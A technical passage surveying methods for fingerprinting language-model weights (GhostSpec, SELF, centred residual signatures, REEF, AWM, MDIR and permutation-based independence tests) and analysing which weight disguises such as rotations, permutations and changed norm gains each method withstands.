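Another way to handle the stream coordinates is to use only numbers that don't depend on them. A matrix turns the unit sphere into an ellipsoid, and the matrix's singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. Rotating the space before or after applying the matrix doesn't change those lengths.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, introduced GhostSpec, which takes the singular values of two products from every layer:

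WqᵀWk and WoWv.

Changes inside an attention head cancel in the products. Reordering the heads doesn't affect the products either, because each one is a sum over heads. Permuting the residual stream or flipping its signs turns a product M into PᵀMP, which has the same singular values. Wang and colleagues also give a proof for the query-key product that covers models with rotary position encoding.

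To compare two layers, GhostSpec keeps the largest singular values, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and takes the mean squared difference. An alignment step then pairs the layers of the two models, with a penalty for skipping layers, so the models can differ in depth. Finally, the method converts the average distance d along the best pairing into a score,

1 − 1/(1 + e^(−k(d − τ))), with k = 1,000 and τ = 0.00371.

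Identical models have d = 0 and score 0.9761, which is the maximum. Wang and colleagues counted a pair as related above 0.85.

GhostSpec scored 0.9761 on both of two disguised versions of Llama 2 7B. One disguise reordered the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks, which GhostSpec never uses, so that test could not have failed. The other was informative because it rotated and scaled the attention matrices. In a separate comparison on a disguised Llama 2 chat model, the singular values of the four raw attention matrices gave a score of only 0.2585, while those of the matrices' products gave 0.9761. The products are needed because an invertible matrix inside a head can stretch Wv and shrink Wo, which changes their individual singular values but leaves their product unchanged.

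Zhang and colleagues combine two kinds of spectrum in SELF. They take the singular values of WqᵀWk, as GhostSpec does, and add the eigenvalues of WqWkᵀ. An eigenvalue of a square matrix N is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Nv = λv. Under the disguise used above, the second product becomes

(CWqP)((Cᵀ)⁻¹WkP)ᵀ = C(WqWkᵀ)C⁻¹,

and multiplying by C on one side and C⁻¹ on the other never changes the eigenvalues.

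The two products have the same nonzero eigenvalues. This is true of AB and BA for any matrices A and B, so WqWkᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as WkᵀWq, which is the transpose of the first product, and transposing a matrix does not change its eigenvalues. SELF therefore uses the singular values and nonzero eigenvalues of a single matrix. The eigenvalues still add information because they depend on how the directions the matrix stretches relate to the directions it maps them to, while the singular values give only the amount of stretching.

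SELF takes the 256 largest values of each kind from each of the first eight layers, 4,096 numbers in total, and adds up the absolute differences between two models' numbers. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 24. In their main comparison, with Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B as the known models, the derivatives had sums below 21 and the unrelated models had sums above 34.

They also applied two disguises to OPT-1.3B, an older open-weight model. Reordering the residual stream changed the output scores by at most 0.00008 and moved the fingerprint by 0.0049. Inserting random invertible matrices into the query-key pairs of the first eight layers moved it by 0.0259. Both shifts are far below the threshold. The second disguise is possible in OPT because OPT adds position information to the embeddings. Models with rotary encoding permit only a small subset of these matrices, and the proof covers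 that subset too.

The two groups reached different conclusions about the value-output product. Wang and colleagues found that including it widened the gap between the average scores of related and unrelated models from 0.71 to 0.74. Zhang and colleagues looked at the worst cases, subtracting the largest distance among related models from the smallest distance among unrelated ones. This margin was 11.3 for the query-key weights but −8.1 for the value-output weights, so the distances for related and unrelated models overlapped. The studies used different distances, models and criteria, and the average gap can be wide even when some pairs are badly placed. The worst cases matter more to someone deciding about a single suspect model.

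Changing the norm gains affects both methods. Suppose WqᵀWk has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the gains are 1 and 3. Absorbing the gains into the weights changes the product's rows to (2, 0) and (0, 9), and its singular values from 2 and 1 to 9 and 2. Neither team tested a disguise that combined a rotation with altered gains. Multiplying the gains into the weights, which repairs HuRef, also works here. A rotation then turns the query-key product M into QᵀMQ, which has the same singular values. For SELF's eigenvalues, the corrected product is WqΓ²Wkᵀ, where Γ is the diagonal matrix of gains.

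### The centred residual signature

Thakur and Khoury's centred residual signature starts from the feed-forward product M = DU, or the equivalent product of output and input matrices in older blocks. It compares the entries of M directly, so it keeps far more information than a spectrum does.

It first removes a part that trained models have in common. In a network with residual connections, training tends to give M a large component along the identity matrix. When Thakur and Khoury trained a 24-layer network without residual connections, that pattern didn't appear. Because independently trained models also develop it, it says nothing about ancestry. The method subtracts it:

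R = M − (tr(M)/d) I,

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries and d is the width of the stream. It then scales R to length 1, compares the blocks of the two models by cosine similarity, finds the best one-to-one pairing of blocks, and averages the similarities. On small GPT-2-style models, the subtraction reduced the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

The first benchmark used small residual networks, with 16 blocks and a width of 48, trained on synthetic regression tasks. Thakur and Khoury made 15 descendants from each of two original networks by fine-tuning, adding noise, pruning and quantisation. For comparison, they also trained 8 independent networks and 3 distilled students. The second benchmark used the 30-million-parameter GPT-2-style models and contained 21 related and 24 unrelated pairs.

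They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The signature scored 1.0 on both benchmarks, but so did ordinary cosine similarity of the weights, so the extra steps did not improve the ranking when the weights were not disguised.

The methods' scores diverged once Thakur and Khoury disguised the descendants. On the residual networks, reordering the hidden units lowered the AUROC of weight cosine to 0.86, and reordering followed by rescaling lowered it to 0.80. Rescaling alone lowered the AUROC of the distance between singular values of the raw weights to 0.0, so this method ranked every unrelated pair as closer than every related one. The centred signature stayed at 1.0 throughout, even after a few more rounds of fine-tuning. It also scored 1.0 on the GPT-2 models,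 where Thakur and Khoury could test only reordering because GPT-2's activation function doesn't allow the rescaling they used.

They then shuffled the hidden units of instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The cosine similarity to the base model dropped by between 0.93 and 0.99, while the signature's score changed by less than 0.0000001. The algebra guarantees that shuffling doesn't change the score, so the experiment mainly confirms that the code is correct and that rounding doesn't matter.

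The Llama 2 case study, in which the weights were not disguised, compared the 7-billion-parameter base model with three descendants and seven independently trained models of the same shape. The chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna 0.996 and Code Llama 0.336. Thakur and Khoury write that all seven independent models scored below 0.00005 in absolute value, but their table gives 0.0004 for one of them, OpenLLaMA. Code Llama's score is still about 800 times higher than that, so the scores still separate the descendants from the independent models.

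#### What a rotated residual stream does to the signature

When someone rotates the stream and all gains are equal to 1, the down matrix becomes QᵀD and the up matrix becomes UQ. The product M turns into QᵀMQ, and

QᵀMQ = (tr(M)/d) I + QᵀRQ.

Rotation leaves the identity part unchanged, but the method discards that part and compares only R, which becomes QᵀRQ. The average of QᵀRQ over all rotations is (tr(R)/d) I, which is zero because R has zero trace. The expected similarity between a model and its randomly rotated copy is therefore zero, the same as for unrelated models.

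Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that a rotation would destroy the score, but they argue that the learned gains in models such as Llama and Mistral prevent anyone from applying one. The gains prevent this only if they stay where they are, and Zhu and colleagues showed by rotating Llama 2 that the neighbouring matrices can absorb them.

Reordering the coordinates of the stream is a simpler disguise that causes the same problem for the signature and doesn't require absorbing anything. It turns R into PᵀRP, which moves almost every entry to a new place. This works for both common types of normalisation, including the one in GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues tested this disguise on OPT-1.3B, and it left the outputs practically unchanged. In their tests, Thakur and Khoury reordered only the hidden units inside each block.

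Multiplying the gains into U isn't enough to repair the signature, because the rotation remains. The verifier could express the product in tokens, as HuRef does, or find the rotation and undo it before comparing entries.

### REEF: comparing activations

The last method compares the models' activations, the vectors they compute between input and output, instead of their weights. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) runs the same m texts through both models. Let X be a matrix of the first model's activations at some layer, with one row per text, and let Y be the same for the second model. X and Y can have different widths.

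The two models have different coordinates, so the rows of X and Y aren't directly comparable. The comparison therefore uses the matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which contain the dot product of every pair of texts within one model. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, measures how well these two matrices agree. With H = I − (1/m)11ᵀ, which subtracts averages (1 here is a column of ones), the linear version is

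CKA(X, Y) = tr(XXᵀH YYᵀH) / √(tr(XXᵀH XXᵀH) · tr(YYᵀH YYᵀH)).

This is the cosine similarity of the two centred matrices. It is 1 if both models place the texts in the same arrangement, up to rotation and overall size.

The REEF paper proves that permuting the columns of X or Y, or multiplying either matrix by a positive number, doesn't change CKA. The same argument covers any rotation Q, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. New norm gains don't change CKA either, provided that the verifier reads the residual stream before normalisation, where the disguised model's stream is an exact rotation of the original's regardless of the gains. The changes to hidden units and attention heads don't alter the stream. REEF is therefore the only one of the five methods that needs no correction for the standard output-preserving changes.

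The main experiment used 200 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. At layer 18, the average CKA with Llama 2 7B was 0.9973 for derivatives and 0.2223 for unrelated models. When Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen1.5 models were permuted or scaled, REEF gave a similarity of 1.0000 every time.

The permutation test also gave HuRef a similarity of only 0.19 on Llama 2, compared with 0.98 and 0.99 on the other two models. This is weak evidence against HuRef, because a comparison of the models' output scores fell to 0 in the same test, and a function-preserving change doesn't affect those scores. The permutation therefore seems to have changed what the models compute. If so, it wasn't one of the changes that HuRef's products cancel.

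### The methods side by side

The second column lists changes that leave the fingerprint the same according to a published proof or the algebra above. All entries describe the methods as published, without multiplying in the gains.

| Method | Unchanged by | Disguises tested | Fails under |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | Permutation and sign flips of the stream; changes inside heads; reordering of hidden units | Rotation with new gains on Llama 2 7B and two fine-tunes (failed) | New gains, with or without rotation; sign flips of hidden units, in M₃ |
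| GhostSpec | Changes inside heads; reordering of heads; permutation and sign flips of the stream | Rotation and scaling inside heads on Llama 2 7B (passed) | New gains, with or without rotation |
| SELF | The same changes as GhostSpec | Permutation of the stream and changes inside heads on OPT-1.3B (passed) | New gains, with or without rotation |
| Centred residual signature | Reordering, sign flips and reciprocal scaling of hidden units; changes inside heads | Reordering and scaling on small networks; reordering on GPT-2-style and 7B-scale models (all passed) | Permutation, sign flips or rotation of the stream; new gains |
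| REEF | All of the above, if it reads the residual stream | Permutation and scaling on three 7B models (passed) | None of these changes |

Changes in the feed-forward blocks don't affect GhostSpec or SELF, because neither method uses those blocks. The centred signature is immune to changes inside attention heads for the same reason. Leaving out a component is a valid defence for a verifier, but the method then can't detect inheritance in that component.

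### What an invariant has to give up

A fingerprint must exclude everything that a disguise can alter but keep something that only one training run could have produced. The product M = DU shows how these requirements can conflict. Its trace stays the same when someone reorders the hidden units or rotates the stream (with the gains multiplied in), but Thakur and Khoury found that the relative size of the trace reached an AUROC of only 0.417 as a test of ancestry, which is worse than guessing. The remainder R identifies the training run almost perfectly, but a rotation scrambles it.

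Spectra fall somewhere in between. Two models trained in the same way from different random weights could develop similar singular values, since these depend partly on the width, the optimiser and the length of training. In the GPT-2-style benchmark, where all the original models had the same training recipe, the singular values of the raw weights reached an AUROC of only 0.73, even when the weights were not disguised. That result doesn't apply directly to GhostSpec and SELF, which use products rather than raw weights. But their tests were easier, because most of the unrelated models came from different developers and had different recipes. Even so, OPT-6.7B scored 0.50 against Llama 2 7B in GhostSpec, about halfway between an unrelated model and a copy.

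REEF is the most robust of the five, but it measures ancestry least directly. It uses CKA, which measures whether two models arrange texts in a similar way, and models can learn similar arrangements from similar data. On Thakur and Khoury's benchmarks, where the independent models and distilled students were trained for the same task, CKA had an AUROC of 0.83 on the residual networks and 0.86 on the language models. CKA also depends on the choice of texts. In the SELF paper's tests, the CKA between Llama 2 7B and unrelated models ranged from about 0.2 to 0.68 across datasets.

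SELF and REEF give different results for FuseLLM-7B, whose developers started from the weights of Llama 2 7B and trained it to imitate the outputs of two other models, OpenLLaMA and MPT. Both methods link it to Llama 2, with a SELF distance of 0.44 and a REEF score of 0.9996. For OpenLLaMA and MPT, SELF gives distances of 56 and 45, far beyond its threshold, while REEF gives scores of 0.67 and 0.62, which the REEF paper counts as correct identifications. SELF is correct if the claim is that FuseLLM inherited weights. A developer complaining about imitation might prefer REEF's result, though unrelated models can also score in that range.

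Existing spectral fingerprints discard much more information than they need to in order to withstand the disguises. A product such as WqᵀWk in Llama 2 7B has about 16.8 million entries, and a rotation of the stream has 8.4 million free parameters. With the gains multiplied in, that leaves about 8.4 million independent numbers that no rotation can alter, but the singular values keep just 4,096. All 32 layers must use the same rotation, so a verifier that works out the rotation from one part of the model can compare the full weights everywhere else.

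## Undoing the changes before comparing weights

A verifier who knows how someone rearranged a model can reverse the rearrangement and compare the weights directly, without discarding any information. In practice, the verifier has to estimate the rearrangement from the two models. Verifiers usually start with the embedding matrix, because each of its rows corresponds to a known token in the vocabulary.

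If someone rotates the residual stream by Q, the suspect's embedding matrix is

E′ = EQ + N,

where N stands for other changes, such as fine-tuning. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens, so E has 131 million entries, while Q has only 8.4 million free parameters. The norm gains don't appear in the equation, because the embeddings enter the stream before any normalisation. New gains, which defeat most of the published invariants, therefore don't interfere with estimating Q.

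### AWM: pairing the coordinates

AWM, the method of Zeng and colleagues, assumes that Q only reorders the coordinates, flips some signs and multiplies everything by a constant. It keeps only the rows of E and E′ for tokens in both vocabularies, so each column lists the values of one stream coordinate across the shared tokens. It then computes the cosine similarity between every column of E and every column of E′, and takes absolute values because a column with a flipped sign has a similarity near −1 with its original.

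AWM then gives each column of E its own partner in E′ so that the absolute similarities add up to as much as possible. This is an assignment problem. Suppose the similarities for two coordinates are

- first column of E: 0.9 and −0.8
- second column of E: 0.8 and 0.1

Choosing the largest entry first, 0.9, leaves only 0.1 for the second pair, for a total of 1.0. The other pairing has a higher total, 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total in time that grows as n³, without trying all n! pairings. AWM then flips the sign of any column whose similarity to its match is negative, which here is the first column.

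AWM applies the recovered order and signs to the parent's query and key matrices, then compares them with the suspect's using CKA, which REEF also uses. For a query matrix W with one column per stream coordinate, CKA is computed from WᵀW, which contains the dot product of every pair of columns. The final score is the average absolute CKA over the query and key matrices of all layers. Vicuna 1.5 scores 99.95% against Llama 2 7B, and the independently trained Mistral 7B scores 0.63%.

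Zeng and colleagues use an unbiased version of CKA, which ignores the diagonal of WᵀW and corrects for the averages of the remaining entries. Ignoring the diagonal matters because every column in any model has a large dot product with itself. For two independent square matrices of random numbers, ordinary CKA is about 0.5, while the unbiased version is close to 0. In their tests, fine-tuned derivatives scored an average of 356 standard deviations from the mean of unrelated pairs with the unbiased version, and 18 with the ordinary one.

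The method still worked when Zeng and colleagues used only about 100 shared tokens to recover the order and signs, which is useful if the suspect model has a different tokenizer.

### Which rotations AWM can undo

Zeng and colleagues disguised five models, including Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, in four ways: permutation, sign flips, constant scaling and "orthogonal" transformation. AWM gave a similarity of 100% in all twenty cases. The result for orthogonal transformations covers only rotations inside attention, not rotations of the residual stream. The experiment uses the changes derived in the paper's theoretical part, which excludes most rotations of the stream, so the only general rotations left are those that the rotary position encoding permits inside attention.

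The algebra shows why the two kinds of rotation differ. A rotation U inside attention turns W into UW, and

(UW)ᵀ(UW) = WᵀUᵀUW = WᵀW,

so CKA can't change, and the 100% mainly confirms that the code is correct. Rotating the stream turns W into WQ, and WᵀW becomes QᵀWᵀWQ. AWM would have to undo Q first, but it can undo only permutations and signs. At width 4,096, the entries of a random rotation are typically about 1/64. The cosine similarities between columns would be about as small, and the best pairing of columns would be meaningless. The final CKA score should then be near zero, because the average of QᵀWᵀWQ over all rotations has nothing off the diagonal, and the unbiased version ignores the diagonal.

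AWM would therefore probably classify the rotated copy of Llama 2 that Zhu and colleagues made as unrelated to Llama 2. Changing the norm gains could lower the score even without a rotation, unless the verifier first multiplies each model's gains into its query and key matrices, as with the invariants.

### MDIR: finding the best-fitting rotation

MDIR, the method of Zhang and Goldstein, allows any rotation. It looks for the orthogonal matrix X that minimises the sum of squared differences between E′ and EX, known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. A rotation doesn't change the size of E, so

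‖E′ − EX‖² = ‖E′‖² + ‖E‖² − 2 tr(XᵀM), where M = EᵀE′.

Only the last term depends on X, so the best rotation maximises tr(XᵀM). The singular value decomposition writes M as AΣBᵀ, where A and B are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace is largest at Q̂ = ABᵀ.

Q̂ is also the orthogonal part of the polar decomposition, which splits a matrix into a symmetric part that only stretches and an orthogonal part that only rotates. For example, if two tokens have embeddings (2, 0) and (0, 1), and Q has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), then the disguised embeddings are (1.2, 1.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), and M has the rows (2.4, 3.2) and (−0.8, 0.6). M is Q with its first row multiplied by 4, so removing the stretch returns Q exactly. The same is true of full-size models if there has been no further training, because M is then (EᵀE)Q and EᵀE only stretches. The answer is unique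 only if the models share at least as many tokens as the stream has coordinates, so the 100 tokens that are enough for AWM are too few for MDIR.

#### From a rotation to a p-value

Unrelated models also have a best-fitting rotation, so finding one doesn't show that two models are related. MDIR tests whether Q̂ is unusually close to a permutation matrix. It solves an assignment problem to choose n entries of Q̂, one from each row and column, with the largest possible sum. This sum is the trace t in the formula below. For an exact copy, reordered or not, t = n.

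The null hypothesis is that the models are independent and that Q̂ is therefore equally likely to be any rotation. For one permutation chosen in advance, the sum then behaves like the trace of a random rotation, and its chance of reaching t is about exp(−t²/2). MDIR picks the best of n! permutations, so it multiplies by their number:

p ≤ n! · exp(−t²/2).

The factor exp(−t²/2) looks like the tail of a normal distribution, but the error of the normal approximation can be much larger than the probabilities at issue, so Zhang and Goldstein treat the eigenvalues of a random rotation as particles that repel each other, and calculate how unlikely they are to crowd to one side. They obtain t²/2 as the leading term in the exponent for t up to n/2, and a still smaller probability beyond that. The result holds in the limit of large n, and they drop a constant, so the formula isn't a strict bound for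 a particular model. That could matter if t is close to the threshold, but hardly if p has thousands of zeros after the decimal point.

The search has a weakness in that it ignores signs. If someone flips the sign of half the coordinates, about half of the large entries in Q̂ become negative and t falls to about n/2. That is still significant in a model of ordinary width, but the recovered order would be wrong for the flipped half. If someone flips every sign in an otherwise unchanged copy, Q̂ is −I and the best sum is 0. Taking absolute values, as AWM does, would fix this. It multiplies the number of candidates by 2ⁿ, but for n = 896 that raises the threshold for t only from 102 to 108.

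### Replacing the tokenizer

Zhang and Goldstein tested MDIR on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has a stream of width 896. They replaced its tokenizer with GPT-NeoX's and its embeddings with a new matrix initialized to zero. They kept all the other weights, then trained the whole model on 12.05 billion tokens.

| Training tokens (billions) | Trace t | p | Coordinates matched correctly, of 896 |
|---|---|---|---|
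| 1.64 | 94.5 | Not significant | 110 |
| 3.28 | 179.6 | 10^−4,750 | 828 |
| 4.82 | 254.6 | 10^−11,813 | 896 |
| 12.05 | 325.9 | 10^−20,806 | 896 |

The natural logarithm of 896! is about 5,199, so the bound drops below 1 only if t²/2 exceeds 5,199, which means t must be above about 102. At the first measurement, t²/2 is 4,465, so the bound is above 1 and useless. At the last measurement, t²/2 is 53,105, which exceeds 5,199 by 47,906. The bound is therefore about e^−47,906, which matches the reported p-value apart from rounding.

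The new embedding matrix reveals the model's origin even though it contains no inherited weights. The inherited layers still read each kind of information from particular coordinates, so training aligns the new embeddings with the old coordinate system. Replacing the tokenizer therefore doesn't hide the model's origin well once the model has adapted. However, Zhang and Goldstein tested only one small model in a single run, and they didn't rearrange the inherited layers.

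The first row also shows how much evidence the factor n! can hide. If Q̂ were a random rotation, the best permutation would on average leave one coordinate in its original position. Here it left 110, and the chance of a random rotation giving at least that many is below 1/110!, about 10^−178. A verifier who had decided beforehand to count unmoved coordinates would have had overwhelming evidence after 1.64 billion tokens.

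### Adding noise

In their other robustness test, Zhang and Goldstein added random noise to the embeddings of Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.2 3B. When the noise was as large as the weights, the ordinary cosine similarity between the original and noisy embeddings fell to 0.707 in both models, but the trace stayed at 1,022 out of a possible 1,024 for Qwen and 3,048 out of 3,072 for Llama. With three times as much noise, the trace was still 98% of the maximum for Qwen and 93% for Llama.

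This is because M adds up contributions from the whole vocabulary. The consistent part grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number.

The noise ruined the models long before it hid them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%, Qwen fell from 50.4% to 27.1% and Llama from 54.1% to 26.0% at the first of these levels. But random noise is a very inefficient disguise, because it damages the model and is easy to average out, while a rotation does no damage. Replacing the tokenizer reduced the trace to 36% of its maximum, much lower than any noise level did in this test.

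### When the rotation is dense

A dense rotation mixes every coordinate with every other. If someone applies a random one to Llama 2 and changes nothing else, MDIR's polar decomposition recovers it exactly, and undoing it restores the original embeddings, apart from rounding error. But the p-value from the embeddings wouldn't be significant, because it measures only how close the rotation is to a permutation, not how well it fits, and a random rotation is no closer to a permutation than the null hypothesis predicts.

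Zhang and Goldstein warn in their appendix that an insignificant result on the embeddings doesn't rule out a relation, because someone may have used a general rotation. The verifier should then keep Q̂ and continue with other matrices. In the notation used here, a reading matrix W has become W′ = WQ. The verifier undoes the rotation to get W′Q̂ᵀ, then finds the best-fitting rotation between its rows and those of W. If the models are related and nobody has changed the rows, this second rotation is close to the identity. MDIR again searches for the nearest permutation and calculates p, this time also multiplying by the number of layers. It uses the value matrices to match layers, then examines the query, key, value and up matrices of each matched pair.

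MDIR's published steps also leave out the norm gains, so the verifier should multiply them into the reading matrices first.

Someone could also change the rows. Zhang and Goldstein say they can't guarantee recovering a general change inside the value-output pair. Queries and keys are harder to disguise, because the rotary encoding permits far fewer changes. If someone rotated every coordinate pair in a layer of Llama 2 7B by a random angle, the expected trace for an otherwise unchanged copy would still be about 2,100, well above the threshold of about 245 at width 4,096.

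These steps should therefore work on a rotated model, but neither of the paper's two robustness tests includes one. More simply, a verifier could use Q̂ to undo the stream rotation, then compare the product of the down and up matrices entry by entry in each layer. Changes to the hidden units cancel in that product, so the verifier has nothing else to estimate.

#### Without the embeddings

*Privacy from Symmetry* shows how much harder it is to find the rotation without labelled rows. In the paper, a client fine-tunes a public model, rotates it, and sends a server all the weights except the embeddings and the output matrix. To read the client's text, the server tries to recover the rotation by comparing the weights it received with those of the public model.

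The paper tests two methods. The first alternates between estimating the rotation of the stream and the rotation inside attention, using one layer's query and key matrices. The second fits one rotation to all layers together, using the product of the key and query matrices, in which the change inside attention cancels. Each method's score is how often the correct token is among the server's ten best guesses. After fine-tuning on medical abstracts, the first method scored 0% on all four models and the second at most 1.3%. Without the rotation, looking up the nearest public embedding scored between 17% and 39%.

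The researchers fine-tuned heavily, with a learning rate chosen to move the weights far from the originals. Failing to recover tokens also doesn't rule out detecting ancestry. But the comparison suggests that success depends heavily on the labels, which the verifier has in an ordinary dispute over an open-weight model. Even if someone renumbered the vocabulary and hid the tokenizer, a rotation would preserve the length of every embedding. *Privacy from Symmetry* reports that these lengths alone identify nearly every token before the embeddings are fine-tuned.

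### Testing on weights that played no part in the fit

When a verifier tries to undo a flexible change such as a rotation, the fitting alone can make unrelated models look alike. Two independent random matrices with the dimensions of Llama 2's embeddings have a cosine similarity of almost 0, but it rises to about 0.3 after the best-fitting rotation. With only 100 shared tokens, it would rise close to 1, because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions can map almost any 100 random vectors onto any other 100.

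A verifier therefore has to test an estimated transformation on weights that weren't used to estimate it, or correct for the search over possible transformations. AWM estimates the order and signs from the embeddings, then computes its score from the query and key matrices. MDIR's first p-value uses the embeddings for both steps and corrects for the search with a factor of n!, the number of possible permutations. Rotations can't be counted this way because there are infinitely many, so a verifier who fits a dense rotation has to test it on other weights.

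Setting aside some of the tokens for the test isn't enough. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) computed the cosine similarity of every pair among 20,000 tokens in each of several models, then measured how well these similarities agreed between models with the same tokenizer. The correlation was high for most models in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families and low for Gemma 2. Some of the Llama 3 models are pruned versions of others, so agreement between those is expected. The GPT-2 models are more informative because they differ in size and have no known common ancestor. Lee and colleagues had no information about the training data but assume it was largely the same within each family.

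If two embedding matrices of the same width had identical dot products between all pairs of tokens, a rotation would map one exactly onto the other. Similar training can make the dot products of independent models similar, though not identical. A rotation that a verifier fits on half of the tokens may then also fit the other half, even if the models are unrelated. Testing the rotation on the weights inside the layers is safer.

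A verifier should expect some agreement even between independently trained models once their weights are aligned. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes ways to align two such transformers, using one rotation for the residual stream and permutations for the hidden units and attention heads. These methods are meant to bring models with no common ancestor into agreement, so a moderately good alignment isn't by itself evidence of copying. The verifier also needs to know how well independent models agree after the same procedure.

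### Are rotations between independent models really random?

MDIR's p-value depends on the assumption that, for independent models, Q̂ is equally likely to be any rotation. Zhang and Goldstein prove this when one of the embedding matrices consists of independent random numbers from a normal distribution. Rotating such a matrix doesn't change its probability distribution, and Q̂ rotates along with it, so no value of Q̂ is more likely than another.

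That describes a model before training. The argument carries over to a trained model only if rotating the initial weights rotates the final ones in the same way. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) states that this holds for plain gradient descent. If two transformers differ only by a rotation of the residual stream and are trained on the same data in the same order, their outputs stay equal at every step. This property doesn't hold for Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, because Adam scales each coordinate separately.

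Adam's first step depends only on the sign of each coordinate of the gradient, so a gradient of (3, 1) gives a step in the direction (1, 1). Rotating the gradient by 45 degrees turns it into about (1.4, 2.8), and the step is again (1, 1). Rotating that step back gives about (1.4, 0), which points in a different direction from the original step.

In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by rotations inside the attention heads. Under Adam, the paired models diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%. Under gradient descent, such pairs did not diverge. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains a 124-million-parameter transformer less well after a random rotation of its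 parameter space, so Adam's performance depends on the standard coordinates. The norm gains also distinguish these coordinates, whatever the optimiser, because each coordinate has its own gain.

Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that Adam lacks the symmetry, but expect training to follow the gradient closely enough for the method to work. They also trained four models of 291 million parameters, one for each combination of two random seeds and two datasets. The embeddings of models with different seeds showed no significant relation, even when the models were trained on the same data. This is reassuring, but four small models can't establish that a probability is as low as 10^−20,000.

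If independent models share preferred coordinates, Q̂ will tend to match those coordinates, and the calculated p-values will be too small. In the tokenizer experiment, the final trace was 224 above the threshold. Each matched coordinate adds at most 1 to the trace, so chance similarities would have to align hundreds of coordinates to produce that excess. The conclusion that the models are related therefore seems safe, although the exact exponent of the p-value may not be reliable.

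After a dense rotation, the evidence may come from inside attention, where there is more reason to doubt it. In the four-model experiment, the matrices that align the attention weights showed block patterns even between models with different seeds. Zhang and Goldstein attribute the patterns to similar attention features. The rotary encoding may also contribute, because it gives each coordinate pair a fixed speed, and pairs with the same speed could take on similar roles in every model. Whatever the cause, the aligning rotations aren't uniformly random, so p-values from query and key matrices need to be checked against independent models.

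Permutations and sign flips avoid much of this difficulty. Singh points out that applying them before training with Adam has the same effect as applying them afterward, since reordering the coordinates only reorders their squared gradients, and squaring removes the signs. If the initial weights have no preferred order, the coordinates of two independent models therefore remain in random order relative to each other after training. The p-value of 10^−178 for the 110 unmoved coordinates in the tokenizer experiment relies only on this weaker assumption, not on random rotations. But anyone can make that test fail by reordering the stream's coordinates before publishing the model.

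## Testing whether two models were trained independently

A similarity score is evidence of shared ancestry only if independent models rarely reach it. A verifier therefore needs to know what scores unrelated models get, but training many of them for comparison is expensive. Zhu and colleagues instead get the comparison scores by shuffling the weights of a single model.

### Ranking the real model among shuffled copies

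The test compares a reference model with a suspect of the same architecture. It works with any measure of similarity, such as the distance between the two models' weights with a minus sign in front. The verifier takes three steps:

- compute the similarity between the reference and the suspect;
- make T copies of the reference, each with its hidden units in a new random order, and compute every copy's similarity to the suspect;
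- count the copies that are more similar to the suspect than the original is, breaking ties at random.

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of more similar copies) / (T + 1).

With T = 99, two more similar copies give p = 3/100. If the original is more similar than all 99 copies, p = 1/100, the smallest value the test can give. (The pseudocode in the paper is off by one and would return 0 in this case, but the theorem and the published results use 0.01.)

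The p-value is exact under two assumptions. The random initialisation must treat all hidden units alike, so that every order of the units is equally likely. Training must treat them alike too, so that shuffling the units before training has the same effect as shuffling them afterwards:

A(π(θ)) = π(A(θ)),

where θ is the initial weights, A is training and π is a reordering. Plain gradient descent and Adam satisfy this, because their updates don't depend on a unit's position in the list. The reference could then just as easily have come out of training in the order of any of its copies. If the suspect is independent of the reference, the original is equally likely to take each of the 100 ranks, and the probability of p = 0.01 is exactly 1%.

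The false positive rate holds whatever data the developers used. Training on the same text may make two models more similar, but it also makes the shuffled copies more similar. The test makes no assumptions about how the suspect model was trained, so a reference model's developer can trust the false positive rate without trusting whoever supplied the suspect.

The assumptions can fail for the reference model. Zhu and colleagues mention learning rates that depend on a unit's index, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They extend the proof to cover dropout, which language model developers now seldom use. A more practical concern is sorting. If a compression tool has sorted the hidden units of both models by importance, their orders could agree even if the models have no common ancestor. The reference should therefore be the checkpoint as it came out of training.

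As Zhu and colleagues point out, exact p-values let the verifier set the false positive rate by choosing a threshold. A threshold of 0.01 may be reasonable for one suspect, but screening 100,000 independent models at that threshold should produce about 1,000 false positives. Keeping the chance of even one false positive to 1% requires a threshold of 10^−7, and the test needs at least about ten million copies to give a p-value that small.

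### A faster test based on rank correlation

To avoid making millions of copies, Zhu and colleagues use the order of the hidden units. They compute the cosine similarity between every row of the reference's up matrix and every row of the suspect's, then pair the rows to maximize the total similarity, as AWM does with the coordinates of the residual stream.

If the suspect is an ordinary fine-tune, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely, for the same reason that every rank was equally likely before. Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing is to the original order. When unit i of the reference pairs with unit π(i) of the suspect, and there are h units,

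r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)).

With four units, the pairing (1, 2, 3, 4) gives r = 1. Swapping the last two gives (1, 2, 4, 3), for which the sum of squared differences is 2 and r = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A standard formula based on the t-distribution converts r into an approximate p-value. The approximation is very good for thousands of units, but the exponents of extremely small p-values aren't reliable.

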